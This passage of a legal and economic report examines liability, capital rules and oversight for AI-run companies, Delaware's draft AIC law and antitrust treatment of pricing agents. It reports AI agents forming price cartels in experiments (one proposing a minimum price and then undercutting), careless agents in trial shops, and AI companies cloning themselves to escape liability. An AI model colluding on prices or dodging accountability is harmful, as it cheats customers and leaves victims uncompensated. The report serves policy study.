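|---|---|---|---|
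| Expected harm to everyone | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected loss to the company | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The testing is worth $100,000 to society and costs half as much. But the company can never lose more than its $1 million, so the testing saves it only $10,000. If it cares only about profit, it won't test. It would do so only if the amount it stood to lose, K, were large enough that

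(0.02 − 0.01) × K ≥ $50,000

which means that K must be at least $5 million.

Limited liability can also keep open a business that ought to close. If this company earns $120,000 a year before paying for any harm, it makes about $100,000 on average without testing, but society as a whole loses $80,000 because the expected harm is $200,000. Even with the testing, the costs would exceed the earnings by $30,000.

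Companies run by people face the same incentives, but their managers have other reasons to be careful. Courts can hold managers liable for their own negligence, and reckless managers may lose their careers or go to prison. None of these threats works on an AI agent. Developers can train agents to be careful, but the trials in real and simulated shops suggest this doesn't always work.

Owners can also spread a risky business over several companies. If the software company's owner split the business into ten companies with $100,000 each, a fault in any one of them might still cause $10 million of harm, but the owner would lose only $100,000. Testing would then save the owner $1,000 a year. A New York taxi owner did much the same with ten companies that had two cabs each. In 1966 the state's highest court refused to hold him personally liable merely because the companies had too little money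 and only the minimum insurance. An automated company could do this more easily, since each new company could have a complete copy of the management.

*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports two researchers' warning that AI-run companies could keep their corporate rights while escaping accountability by cloning themselves. A firm run by people that closes to avoid a lawsuit loses its staff and has to start again, but a copied company could be trading again the next day. Creditors can often recover assets that a debtor has given away to avoid paying them, but copying an agent takes nothing from the original company, so it is unclear what they would recover.

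### Ways to make somebody pay

The simplest remedy is to raise the minimum capital. In the example, raising it from $1 million to $4 million would leave more for the victims but wouldn't change the company's decision, because the testing would still save it only $40,000. To change it, the minimum would have to be $5 million. If cash earns three percentage points less than the company could make by investing it in the business, holding the extra $4 million would cost $120,000 a year, which is more than the value of the harm the testing prevents.

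Compulsory insurance ties up less money. A policy that covers the full $10 million would cost about $200,000 a year without the testing and $100,000 with it, ignoring the insurer's own costs. The company would then spend $50,000 to save $100,000. But this works only if the insurer can check that the company does the testing. If it can't, it has to charge the same price either way, and the company has no financial reason to be careful. Making the company pay the first $1 million of any claim would restore only the original $10,000 saving from testing.

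Insurers may also struggle to price this risk. They have little accident history to use, and a company's record becomes a weaker guide to its future once it replaces its model. Companies that run on the same model may also fail together. An insurer covering a thousand companies like the one in the example would expect about twenty accidents a year without the testing, or $200 million in claims. If one fault in a shared model caused an accident at all thousand at once, the insurer would owe $10 billion. Werbach argues in *Agents, Inc* that existing tort, contract and agency law cannot by itself close the accountability gap that AI agents create. He includes assured funds among the legal measures needed when agents handle money or take significant risks.

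A third option is to make the owners liable for whatever the company can't pay. An owner with $20 million would then have a good reason to approve the testing. An owner with only $500,000 outside the company would not, because they could lose $1.5 million in total and the testing would save $15,000. This encourages wealthy people to hand ownership to people with little to lose. The rule also assumes that owners can tell how careful their AI managers are, which may be difficult. Owners can at least choose a safer model, limit what the company does or buy insurance.

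Developers are sometimes in a better position to prevent harm than the companies that use their models. Suppose a developer could halve the risk at a thousand companies by spending $5 million on better training, while the companies would have to spend $50 million on testing to get the same result. If the developer were liable, it would have a strong reason to pay for the training. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has proposed a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. However, a developer that has published its model's weights can't control what companies do with it, and an owner who never has to pay for harm has less reason to supervise the company. Dividing liability between developers and owners is therefore likely to work better than putting all of it on either.

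Governments could also require every automated company to be owned by a holding company run by people. This would give regulators somebody to question and the agents somebody to report to. It would not by itself change the figures in the example, because the holding company would have limited liability too. If it owned twenty automated companies with $1 million each, an accident at one would still cost it only $1 million. The requirement would strengthen the incentive to test if the holding company also had to guarantee its subsidiaries' debts.

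| Rule | Most the decision-maker can lose | Yearly saving from the testing | Worth $50,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability, $1 million of capital | $1 million | $10,000 | No |
| Minimum capital of $4 million | $4 million | $40,000 | No |
| Minimum capital of $6 million | $6 million | $60,000 | Yes |
| Full insurance, insurer can't check | The premium | $0 | No |
| Full insurance, insurer can check | The premium | $100,000 | Yes |
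| Liable owner with $500,000 | $1.5 million | $15,000 | No |
| Liable owner with $20 million | $10 million | $100,000 | Yes |
| Holding company without a guarantee | $1 million | $10,000 | No |
| Holding company with a guarantee and $20 million | $10 million | $100,000 | Yes |

Insurance that lets the insurer monitor the company is probably the best of these options for victims, because it pays even when the owner has no assets. But it only works if insurers are willing to offer it.

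### Companies with no owner

Owner liability is useless if the company has no owner. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how someone might create such a company under existing American law:

1. A person forms a limited liability company (LLC) and becomes its only member, as the law calls an LLC's owners.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the company's private rulebook, under which the company does whatever a certain program decides.
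3. The person transfers money or other assets to the company.
4. The person resigns as a member.

Under a model statute that many states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule, because the statute lists the rules an agreement can't change and this one isn't on the list. As an alternative, he suggested that two LLCs could own each other.

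Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, warned in 2018 that companies controlled by algorithms would do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to catch helps most. He did not expect governments to stop them, because states often don't know who controls the companies they register, companies can easily move to another jurisdiction, and jurisdictions compete for registration fees.

Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer doubt that courts would accept Bayern's reading, because no legislature meant to create companies without owners. Another difficulty is that the model statute defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is doubtful whether the agreement can still override anything once the last member has left. The question does not seem to have reached a court.

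According to the trade publication GovTech, Delaware's Secretary of State thought that an AI agent probably couldn't start an LLC under present law. That doesn't rule out Bayern's method, in which a person starts the company and leaves. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) recall that one of them published an essay in *Science* in 2023 arguing that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents AI from operating a company with no human in charge.

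Whether a company can exist without members may matter less than this debate suggests. Somebody who wants an AI to run a company freely can remain its owner on paper and never interfere. If that person has no money, victims are no better off than if the company had no owner. The main difference is that a court can still order the owner to act, such as by switching the agent off.

### Delaware's draft law

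Delaware is the legal home of nearly 2.3 million businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026). In 2025 the state passed a resolution in favour of a regulatory sandbox for AI, a supervised trial in which selected firms are exempt from some rules, but the sandbox still needed legislation (Delaware News, *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*, 2025). A draft from June 2026 would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, which an AI agent manages "without routine human supervision or intervention" (Delaware General Assembly, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, 2026).

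An AIC must have exactly one owner, called a member. If that member dies, dissolves or goes bankrupt and nobody takes its place, the AIC must close. This rule blocks Bayern's first method. An AIC also can't be the member of another AIC. But the draft doesn't expressly forbid an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that in turn owns the AIC, so Bayern's circular method might still work unless officials objected.

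The AIC would not be strictly fully automated, because only the member can sue to enforce the company's rights, and the member has to sign most official filings. If the company loses its agent, the member must run it and appoint a new one within 30 days.

The member must put in enough cash or cash-like securities to make the company "adequately capitalized". The company's assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or cash-like securities. It must also be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its type of business. Under the draft, the Secretary of State sets the minimum. Insurance is optional for an AIC, so this minimum would largely determine how much victims could collect.

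The agent must make a signed record of every action, and the member must keep these records for at least two years after the test. People can bring some claims up to three years after the company publishes notice that it is closing, when the records may already be gone.

The draft also presumes that an AIC knows whatever its agent knows or can work out from its training, and that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions. In the Singapore trading case, the judges had to ask what a programmer knew when he wrote the code. Under Delaware's draft, a court could ask what the agent knew instead. The presumption about knowledge may be too broad, since a large language model could derive an enormous number of facts from its training without having considered them.

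An AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity and not an individual. It could review contracts for other companies but couldn't sell candles to shoppers the way Andon Market does. Before any dealings, it must give the counterparty the member's contact details, a registration number, the expected end date and the addresses for complaints. It must also explain the liability shield and make clear that Delaware doesn't endorse the test.

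A warning like this helps those who can refuse to trade or ask for a deposit. But bystanders, such as the patients of a hospital that buys an AIC's software, can still be harmed, and the draft's disclosure rules don't cover them.

A committee with ten voting members decides who may join. It includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court and the chair of its AI commission. The governor appoints four others and the Secretary appoints two, and each can dismiss their own appointees at will. Since the governor also appoints the Secretary, seven of the ten votes depend directly or indirectly on the governor. Applicants can ask for exemptions from particular state rules, but the agency that enforces a rule can veto any exemption from it. Criminal and consumer protection laws always apply.

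**Shutdown and duration.** The applicant must swear that it has the technical means to shut down the agent. The Secretary or a chosen official can suspend a test immediately and order the AIC to dissolve, for example on reasonable grounds to believe the AIC is about to break the law. The draft has no rule about copies of the agent, so it is unclear whether shutting down one copy would be enough. A test can last up to 24 months, and the sandbox closes 30 months after it opens. The law expires 36 months after it passes unless the legislature extends it.

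An applicant can't appeal to a court if the committee rejects it or shuts down its test. Outsiders can't contest an admission through the usual procedure for challenging official decisions. Lawsuits over an AIC's transactions go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which has no juries. Appeals from that court go to the state's Supreme Court, so the Chief Justice could face a case about a company he had helped admit.

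Most records that the officials receive, including complaints, would be exempt from public records requests. The officials could share these records with other regulators and would have to publish a final report, but a company choosing between two AICs couldn't check the complaints against either one. This removes one of the better ways for a company whose agents can change overnight to establish a reputation.

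### What an AIC's owner would pay

The member is not liable for an AIC's debts merely because it owns the company. Courts sometimes make owners pay when a company was only their instrument, but the draft rules this out if the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time of the harm. The exceptions are fraud, wilful lawbreaking, and business that the member knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. The member can also be liable for its own conduct under other laws, for example if it negligently chose a faulty agent.

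These exceptions probably wouldn't help the victims in the example. Selling software to hospitals was the company's purpose, and skipping $50,000 of testing may be careless but isn't normally fraud or a deliberate breach of the law. If the Secretary had set the minimum at $1 million and the company met it, victims would receive $1 million of the $10 million they lost. They might argue that $1 million was not "sufficient capital" for such a risky business. A court that agreed could take away part of the owner's protection, but nobody would know in advance whether it would.

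Another clause, however, seems to make the owner pay for everything if read literally. The member must keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and the company's creditors can enforce this duty. After the accident, the company would have $1 million and owe $10 million. It would need more than $11 million to be adequately capitalized again, so the member would have to add over $10 million. A wealthy owner would then approve the testing, because it would be worth $100,000 to them.

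The drafters can hardly have intended that, because Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, quotes the principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, describing the liability shield as the incentive to join. The member could also dissolve the company after an accident, and the draft would then limit the member's liability to what it received from the winding up. The legislature would have to decide which of these rules takes priority to avoid a long lawsuit after the first serious accident.

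Even the literal reading has a gap. The sandbox admits only entities, so a person who wanted an AIC would have to own it through another company, such as an ordinary LLC. That LLC would then have the duty to add money, and its owner has limited liability too. Applicants must prove they have adequate capital when they apply, but the draft doesn't expressly require the parent to keep it afterwards. Requiring the parent to hold enough money or insurance throughout the test would close most of this gap.

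### Delaware's plan and Congress

Quinn reports that the draft was still not before the legislature on 19 November 2026. A member of the subcommittee that worked on it told Spotlight Delaware that lawmakers would not consider it until 2027. Because it creates a tax and fees, it will need three-fifths of the members of both houses to vote for it.

James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October asking for documents about the state's plan to let AI agents run companies. His press release, carried by Targeted News Service, announced an investigation into the plan's "potential for harm" and "lack of transparency". TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Comer wants details of safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and that his inquiry could lead to a federal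 law restricting what states may do. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

The industry's role in the plan is worth examining. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, notes that the case for it came from the official who would run the sandbox, Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and the founder of the firm building it, John Nay, whose company, Norm Ai, leads the public-private partnership behind the project. Spotlight Delaware found no clear evidence that a large company or lobbying group had asked for the sandbox. But the governor replied "On it!" when the billionaire Mark Cuban posted in April that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent.

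Delaware also has money at stake, since taxes and fees on companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI commission that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to the state. This fits LoPucki's warning about competition for fees, although a state that only wanted fees would have had little reason to add a minimum capital requirement and a power to shut companies down.

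### Argentina's non-human corporation

President Javier Milei of Argentina has called for a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would run and that would not need a human shareholder, owner or director. Mentat's *The human-optional corporation* describes the proposal, which he made in a *Financial Times* article. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands already recognise organisations governed largely by software, but Mentat notes that their laws still assume a human is involved at some point.

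The bill that Argentina's government sent to Congress in May 2026 would require more human involvement than the article suggests. Shareholders would be optional, but the company would need a human representative, and the person who sets it up (the promoter) would have unlimited liability. Courts and regulators could contact the representative, who might not be able to pay for harm the company does.

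The promoter's liability could be much stricter than liability under Delaware's shield. If it covers all the harm the company ever does, a promoter with $20 million would approve the testing in the example, but one with $500,000 would not, and victims would still go mostly unpaid. A professional promoter with no assets could register hundreds of such companies for a fee.

It also matters how long the liability lasts. If it ended when the company was registered, it would cover almost none of the company's working life. If it never ended, a promoter could owe millions for a decision an AI made twenty years later, after several changes of model. Few people with money would accept that without insurance, so a strict version of the rule might make insurance compulsory in practice.

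Another problem is that a company without shareholders could keep its profits forever, with nobody who benefits from checking how it spends them. Its promoter would have a reason to watch it, but only to avoid losses. An AIC's owner, by contrast, wants the company to make money and can dissolve it if it goes wrong.

### Whether a legal form makes agents accountable

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that banning AI-run companies would fail, because the activity would move abroad or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. They would rather give agents a recognisable legal form, so that there is a definite entity to sue and a record of what the agent did. Milei's proposal relies on a similar idea. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee that studied the plan, told its June meeting that agents already make transactions for which nobody is clearly accountable if something goes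 wrong.

Registration helps identify who is responsible. If every agent acts for a named company, a court can look at that company's records and assets without working out which copy of a model acted.

But existing companies provide much of this. Anyone with a complaint about Luna can sue Andon Labs, and the UN's model law on automated contracts attributes an agent's acts to whoever uses it. An ordinary LLC can already let AI agents run its business under a human owner, who has limited liability.

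| | Ordinary Delaware LLC that uses AI agents | AIC under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | One or more | Exactly one |
| Minimum capital | None | An amount that the Secretary of State sets |
| Record of the agent's actions | No general duty | Every action |
| Notice to trading partners | No special notice | Before any dealings |
| Customers | Anyone | Companies and other entities only |
| Shutdown | Normally through a court | Immediately, by an official |

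An AIC therefore has more duties than an LLC, and joining is voluntary. A careful company might join to get clear rules, an exemption or a stronger liability shield, but a fraudster would stay with an LLC or a company abroad. The sandbox would make its members easier to trace but would have little effect on the agents that most worry Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez. To trace those agents, a state would have to require every company that lets AI agents run its business to keep the same records and give the same notice.

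Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the proposed shield looked too generous and was not justified fully enough, according to TechSpot. The example supports his view for accidents. Limited liability is well justified for companies with many small shareholders, who could not supervise the managers and would never invest if they risked their homes. But an AIC has one owner, who chooses the agent and can switch it off. The best argument for the shield is that nobody would join the test without it, but Delaware could offer limited liability and still require insurance.

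Other critics worry more about power than compensation. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned in his 2024 book *Nexus* that an AI could incorporate, grow rich and donate to politicians, because American corporations already have the rights it would need. The AIC would have a human-controlled owner to limit this danger, which a company without shareholders would lack. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, argued in 2025 that developers should avoid building AI that seems conscious, because people would then campaign for it to have rights and even citizenship. His objection applies less directly here, since a company can own property without being conscious and neither proposal depends on what an AI feels.

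Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had nevertheless passed laws by 2024 that rule out legal personhood for AI. These laws might not stop an AIC from trading there, because the legal person is the company, not the agent. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would affect AICs more directly, because it would also bar AI from serving as a company's manager, director or officer. But the law of the state where a company was formed normally governs how it is managed, so Ohio might have to accept an AIC formed in Delaware unless Ohio wrote a specific exception.

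The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in 2024 that AI systems should have some rights, including the right to hold property and make contracts, because this would make humans safer. Suppose an advanced AI has its own goals, owns nothing, and expects people to switch it off or retrain it. It has little to lose by attacking them, and people who know this have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides could trade and keep what they earned, each would lose years of future gains by attacking, much as the two shops in the repeated game lose future profits by undercutting.

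The argument applies only if AI systems have lasting goals and expect people to respect their rights. Property would also give a hostile AI more resources, and trade prevents conflict only while the AI gains more by trading with people than it could by taking from them. Neither Delaware nor Argentina is proposing this arrangement, since under their proposals the company would own the property and the agent would own nothing.

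If an AI owned property, it could pay damages from it, but it would face the same incentives as the software company. An AI with $1 million would save only $10,000 by spending $50,000 on testing, so it would need insurance or a guarantor before being careful was in its interest.

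## How competition law and market supervision could apply

Customers who pay a few cents too much for a drink usually don't know they have a claim, unlike a hospital that loses $10 million to faulty software. Insurance and minimum capital therefore do little against price-fixing unless somebody detects it first, which is left to competition authorities and customers who sue. In the United States and the European Union, they normally have to prove that rivals coordinated, which would be easy with some AI agents and close to impossible with others.

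### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. A violation requires an agreement between separate companies, which the Supreme Court described in 1984 as a conscious commitment to a common scheme. An agreement between competitors on price is illegal per se, so prosecutors don't have to show that customers paid more, and the companies can't argue that the price was fair. But a company that sets a high price on its own does not violate section 1.

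Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that have the "object or effect" of restricting competition. It also bans concerted practices, in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, even if they never agree on terms. A company that tells a rival what it plans to charge next month can break this rule, and so can the rival that takes the news into account. Companies may still watch the market and adapt to what their rivals do.

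| | Section 1 (US) | Article 101 (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents email one another a minimum price and accept it | Illegal | Illegal |
| Agents reach high prices without any contact | Legal | Legal |
| Rivals rent the same model | Illegal if they agreed to align prices or share sensitive data through it | Illegal if they knew, or could foresee and accepted, that it coordinated their prices |

### Agents that email one another a price

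In Vending-Bench Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and its two rivals accepted. This is the kind of agreement that both laws most clearly forbid. Sol undercut the others at once, but that would not have excused a real company, because the agreement itself is the offence and courts are used to cartel members who cheat.

An offer to collude is harder to punish when nobody accepts it. GPT-5.5 turned down all of Fable 5's invitations, so the two had no agreement that could be punished under section 1 of the Sherman Act. However, the US Federal Trade Commission can act against an invitation to collude under the FTC Act.

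In Europe, receiving a message can also expose a company to liability. In *Eturas*, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message about a cap on online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that judges may presume that an agency which knew of the message took part in collusion, unless it publicly distanced itself or reported the matter. Sending the message did not in itself prove that an agency had read it. With AI agents, receipt would seldom be in doubt, because the company's logs would show whether the message reached the model. An automated company should therefore have its agents refuse such messages in writing and report them.

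### High prices without a message

The agents in Fish and colleagues' and Lee's experiments charged high prices without any contact with each other. In a 2007 case about telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, the US Supreme Court ruled that parallel behavior isn't enough to start a lawsuit if independent decisions could explain it equally well. The EU's court took a similar position in 1993 and accepts parallel prices as proof of coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation.

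Some of the GPT-4 agents wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. Such a note would help an investigator explain why one company kept its price up, but it wouldn't show that the company had reached an understanding with anyone.

In 1962, the law professor Donald Turner gave the classic reason for this gap. A sensible manager can't help considering how rivals will respond to a price cut, and a court can hardly order managers to stop considering it. The argument is weaker for software, because a judge could order a company to remove rivals' prices from its pricing agent's inputs, or to delete a rule that punishes undercutting, and could then check that the company had complied.

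### Rivals that rent the same model

Two competitors can collude without talking to each other if they send their plans to the same consultant, who then sets both their prices. They can also do this through shared pricing software. The leading American case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords.

The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out two separate theories under section 1. The first is that landlords agreed to share confidential data, such as signed leases and renewal offers, which RealPage used to recommend rents to competing landlords. The second is that by adopting software designed to align rents, the landlords agreed to align them. What the landlords knew matters for the second theory, and in its case against one of them, Willow Bridge, the department alleges that landlords understood the likely effect on their pricing.

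A company that merely uses the same software as its rivals is in a much stronger legal position. In August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software. The hotels had not pooled confidential data through the software, and the court held that each hotel's separate decision to buy a licence did not restrain trade.

Two automated companies that rent the same general-purpose model resemble the hotels more than the landlords, because they would have chosen the model for many tasks and it normally wouldn't pass one customer's data to another. They would look more like the landlords if the developer trained a pricing agent on its customers' confidential sales data. Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility of "backdoor collusion", in which a developer sells agents because they keep prices high. If the buyers knew that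 was why the agents were being sold, the second theory against the landlords would fit them well. If they didn't, only the developer would have planned to keep prices high, and section 1 requires an agreement between at least two parties.

The proposed RealPage settlement of November 2025 is the most detailed set of rules so far for a shared pricing system. When the software recommends a rent, it may generally use only public data and the landlord's own. RealPage may train its models on other landlords' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. New models trained on such data can't distinguish between areas smaller than the whole country. If the software limits how far a recommended rent may rise or fall, the limits must be the same in both directions. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

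Under one term, each landlord must individually set the limits within which the software can automatically accept its own recommendations. This assumes that the landlord's judgement is independent of the software, which isn't true if an AI agent makes the landlord's decisions, especially if every landlord uses the same agent.

The government still supported the settlement after reading eight public comments, according to the Federal Register's *Response to Public Comments* (2026). The court had apparently not approved it by July 2026, since the US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge refers to its approval as a future event. The Willow Bridge settlement also bars the landlord from agreeing "expressly or tacitly" with competitors to use a particular pricing product.

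Several states are pursuing their own claims. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports a $7 million settlement between another landlord and nine states. RealPage has argued that its federal settlement makes the states' claims moot, but the states dispute this (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In a separate case, a judge let five attorneys general seek fines and court orders but not compensation for residents, because private settlements already covered it (Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). A jury trial in Washington, D.C., that might have tested the government's theories was set for March 2027, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the judge has cancelled that date.

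### Whose knowledge counts

Agents at two fully automated companies could agree on a price without any person knowing. A civil court would probably still find that there was an agreement, though it might reason that software can't consciously commit to anything. In most states, two programs can form a binding contract that nobody has read, and it would be strange if they could not also form an illegal agreement.

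American companies are already held responsible for employees who ignore their instructions. In 1972 an appeals court upheld a criminal antitrust conviction of Hilton Hotels, even though its purchasing agent in Portland, Oregon, had violated company policy by threatening a supplier with a boycott. If courts treated AI agents the same way, a company could not defend itself by showing that it had told its agent to obey the law. Courts may not do so, because the rule concerns people and because a criminal conviction under the Sherman Act normally requires proof of intent. Delaware's draft law for AI-run companies would remove some of this doubt by attributing the AI agent's knowledge to the company.

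European law is clearer. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a company is liable when an algorithm sets its prices, just as it would be for an employee under its control. The Court of Justice set out a test for outside suppliers in a 2016 Latvian case, in which a consultant had prepared bids for three competitors and used one as the basis for the other two. A company is liable if it controlled the supplier, if it knew of the supplier's plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the plan and accepted the risk. The third condition is well suited to cases where a company rents an AI agent.

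Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people responsible for what they could not have foreseen or prevented. This principle has become a weak defence for the owner of a pricing agent, now that Andon Labs has published several rounds of results in which agents told to maximise profit formed cartels.

Punishment is also difficult. People who fix prices in the United States can go to prison, but an automated company has no managers to imprison, and an owner who never knew about the cartel has probably committed no crime.

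### New laws in California and New York

California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main provisions, in *Business and Professions Code section 16729*, define a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that "uses competitor data to recommend, align, stabilize, set, or otherwise influence a price". They make it illegal to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing someone else to adopt its recommendations.

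The definition of a common pricing algorithm is very broad. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that it does not distinguish between public and confidential data. Two shops are therefore probably using a common pricing algorithm if their agents run on the same language model and read each other's websites before setting prices. But this is legal unless they also conspire or coerce someone, so AB 325 does not change how the law treats high prices that firms reach without communicating. An early version of the bill would have banned pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' confidential data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025), but legislators dropped that rule. They also left "coerces" undefined, so it is unclear whether a discount for following the recommended price would count as coercion.

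AB 325's rule on lawsuits may matter more. Morgan Lewis explains that plaintiffs who allege a conspiracy in federal court generally have to state facts that rule out independent action. In California they now need only make a conspiracy plausible. This could decide cases about AI agents, because the best evidence would be in the company's own logs, which customers can't demand to see until a court lets their claim proceed. The drawback is that innocent companies will have to hand over their logs more often.

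The California Legislature's *SB 763* (2025), a companion bill, raises the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million, or twice the gain or loss from the violation if that is more.

Drivers have already sued fuel retailers under California's antitrust law, accusing them of handing confidential data and pricing decisions to a software supplier, Kalibrate (Law360, *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices*). The defendants include Walmart (PYMNTS, *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing*, 2026). The German study of petrol stations could not establish whether a shared supplier explained the higher margins there, but a lawsuit can force companies to disclose that kind of information.

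New York went further, but only for housing. Its law took effect on 15 December 2025 and was the first state ban on setting rents by algorithm, according to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025). The text, in the New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025), concerns software that performs a "coordinating function". Such software does three things:

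1. It collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from at least two landlords who don't share an owner or manager.
2. It analyses this information, for example by training an algorithm on it.
3. It recommends rents or other lease terms to a landlord.

Under New York's ban on algorithmic rent-setting tools, a landlord who follows a banned tool's recommendations "knowingly or with reckless disregard" has made an unlawful agreement, even without contacting another landlord. This avoids the usual problem of proving that landlords agreed with each other. Software that uses only one landlord's data is generally safe, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025).

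On 29 September 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked the rule for landlords. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) explains that the judge treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects to some extent, and found that the rule probably restricts it too much. The judge called the decision a "close call", and Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that she thought RealPage only "marginally" likely to win. New York's attorney general has asked her to reconsider (Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*), and RealPage has urged her not to (Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

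A fully automated landlord might fall outside both the law and the ruling. If one system gathers the data and sets the rent itself, it arguably makes no recommendation, so it may not perform a coordinating function. For the same reason, its owner would find it harder to argue that the system's output is speech. A legislature that wanted to cover automated companies would have to write "recommends or sets", as California did.

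### Tests that need no agreement

Some researchers would rather judge a pricing program by what it does. In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning programs that keep prices high by rewarding rivals for high prices and punishing them for low ones. A regulator could test for this as Calvano and colleagues did, by showing the program a rival's price cut and observing its response. This test would have detected the programs they studied but missed most of Lee's language models, which seldom punished rivals. Small changes in a language model's instructions can also change its response.

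In 2024 the computer scientist Jason Hartline and two co-authors proposed an audit that needs no access to the seller's pricing program. The auditor checks whether the seller's past prices were reasonable given market conditions. For each price the seller charged, the auditor takes all the days on which it charged that price and calculates how much more it would have earned on those days with a different one, given what rivals were charging. The largest possible improvement is called the seller's regret. A competent seller that competes should have little regret in the long run, whereas a cartel member has high regret because it passes up profit every day by not undercutting its rivals.

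The three companies each sell 30 units a day at $2, and any one of them could win all 90 sales by charging $1.99. The auditor may not know what a unit costs to make, so it looks for a cost that would justify the seller's behavior.

| Cost per unit | Daily profit at $2.00 | Daily profit at $1.99 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 (the true cost) | $30.00 | $89.10 | $59.10 |
| $1.50 | $15.00 | $44.10 | $29.10 |
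| $1.985 | $0.45 | $0.45 | None |

The $2 price makes sense only if each unit costs at least $1.985. A seller could pass the audit by claiming such a cost, as Hartline and two co-authors acknowledged in a 2025 follow-up paper. They suggest that regulators accept only claimed costs that are realistic for the industry. In this example, a few invoices would be enough to show that the claimed cost is false.

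The auditor has to look at each price separately. In a weaker audit, the auditor would check only whether one fixed price for the whole year would have earned more. The 2025 paper shows that a rival can manipulate a program that meets only this weaker standard into charging high prices.

The audit needs the seller's prices and sales, and a way to estimate what it would have sold at prices it rarely charged. The original version therefore required the program to try every possible price occasionally, at random, and to record the probability of choosing each one. A seller that changes its price once a day and tries a particular alternative 0.5% of the time gets about two observations of it a year, which is far too few. A seller that reprices every hour gets about 44. The 2025 version lets a seller leave some prices untried, but the auditor then makes the assumptions about them that are least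 favorable to the seller. Automated companies could easily keep such records, and their frequent repricing would give auditors more data.

Lee's agents would often fail this audit, since they passed up profitable chances to undercut. The audit would therefore cover high prices that neither section 1 nor Article 101 covers. GPT-5 nano would fail too, although it overpriced through incompetence. The result of Hartline's audit doesn't depend on why a seller charged too much, which is sensible if the aim is to protect customers but harsh if failing brings a fine. A seller that keeps its price low for a year to build a customer base could also show high regret, because the audit counts only each day's profit.

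The audit works poorly when prices rise because one company is faster than another. In the earlier example, A moves slowly and charges $8, while B responds within the hour and charges $7.33. B's regret is zero, since its price is the best reply to A's. With B's price held fixed, A could have earned $151.70 by charging $7.11, compared with the $149.33 it made at $8. The audit would clear B, whose speed raised both prices, and find a small fault with A, which knew that B would follow any cut.

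### An experiment with rules and penalties

An audit changes behaviour only if failing it has consequences. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written ban with automatic penalties in simulated Cournot markets, where two companies chose how much of two products to supply. The companies' agents were told to maximise long-run profit and could not message each other. They saw prices, output, market shares and profits from the last 30 rounds and kept their own notes.

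The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each against a copy of itself and against each of the others. These six pairings played 15 times under each of three sets of rules, for a total of 270 runs:

- With no rules, the agents simply competed.
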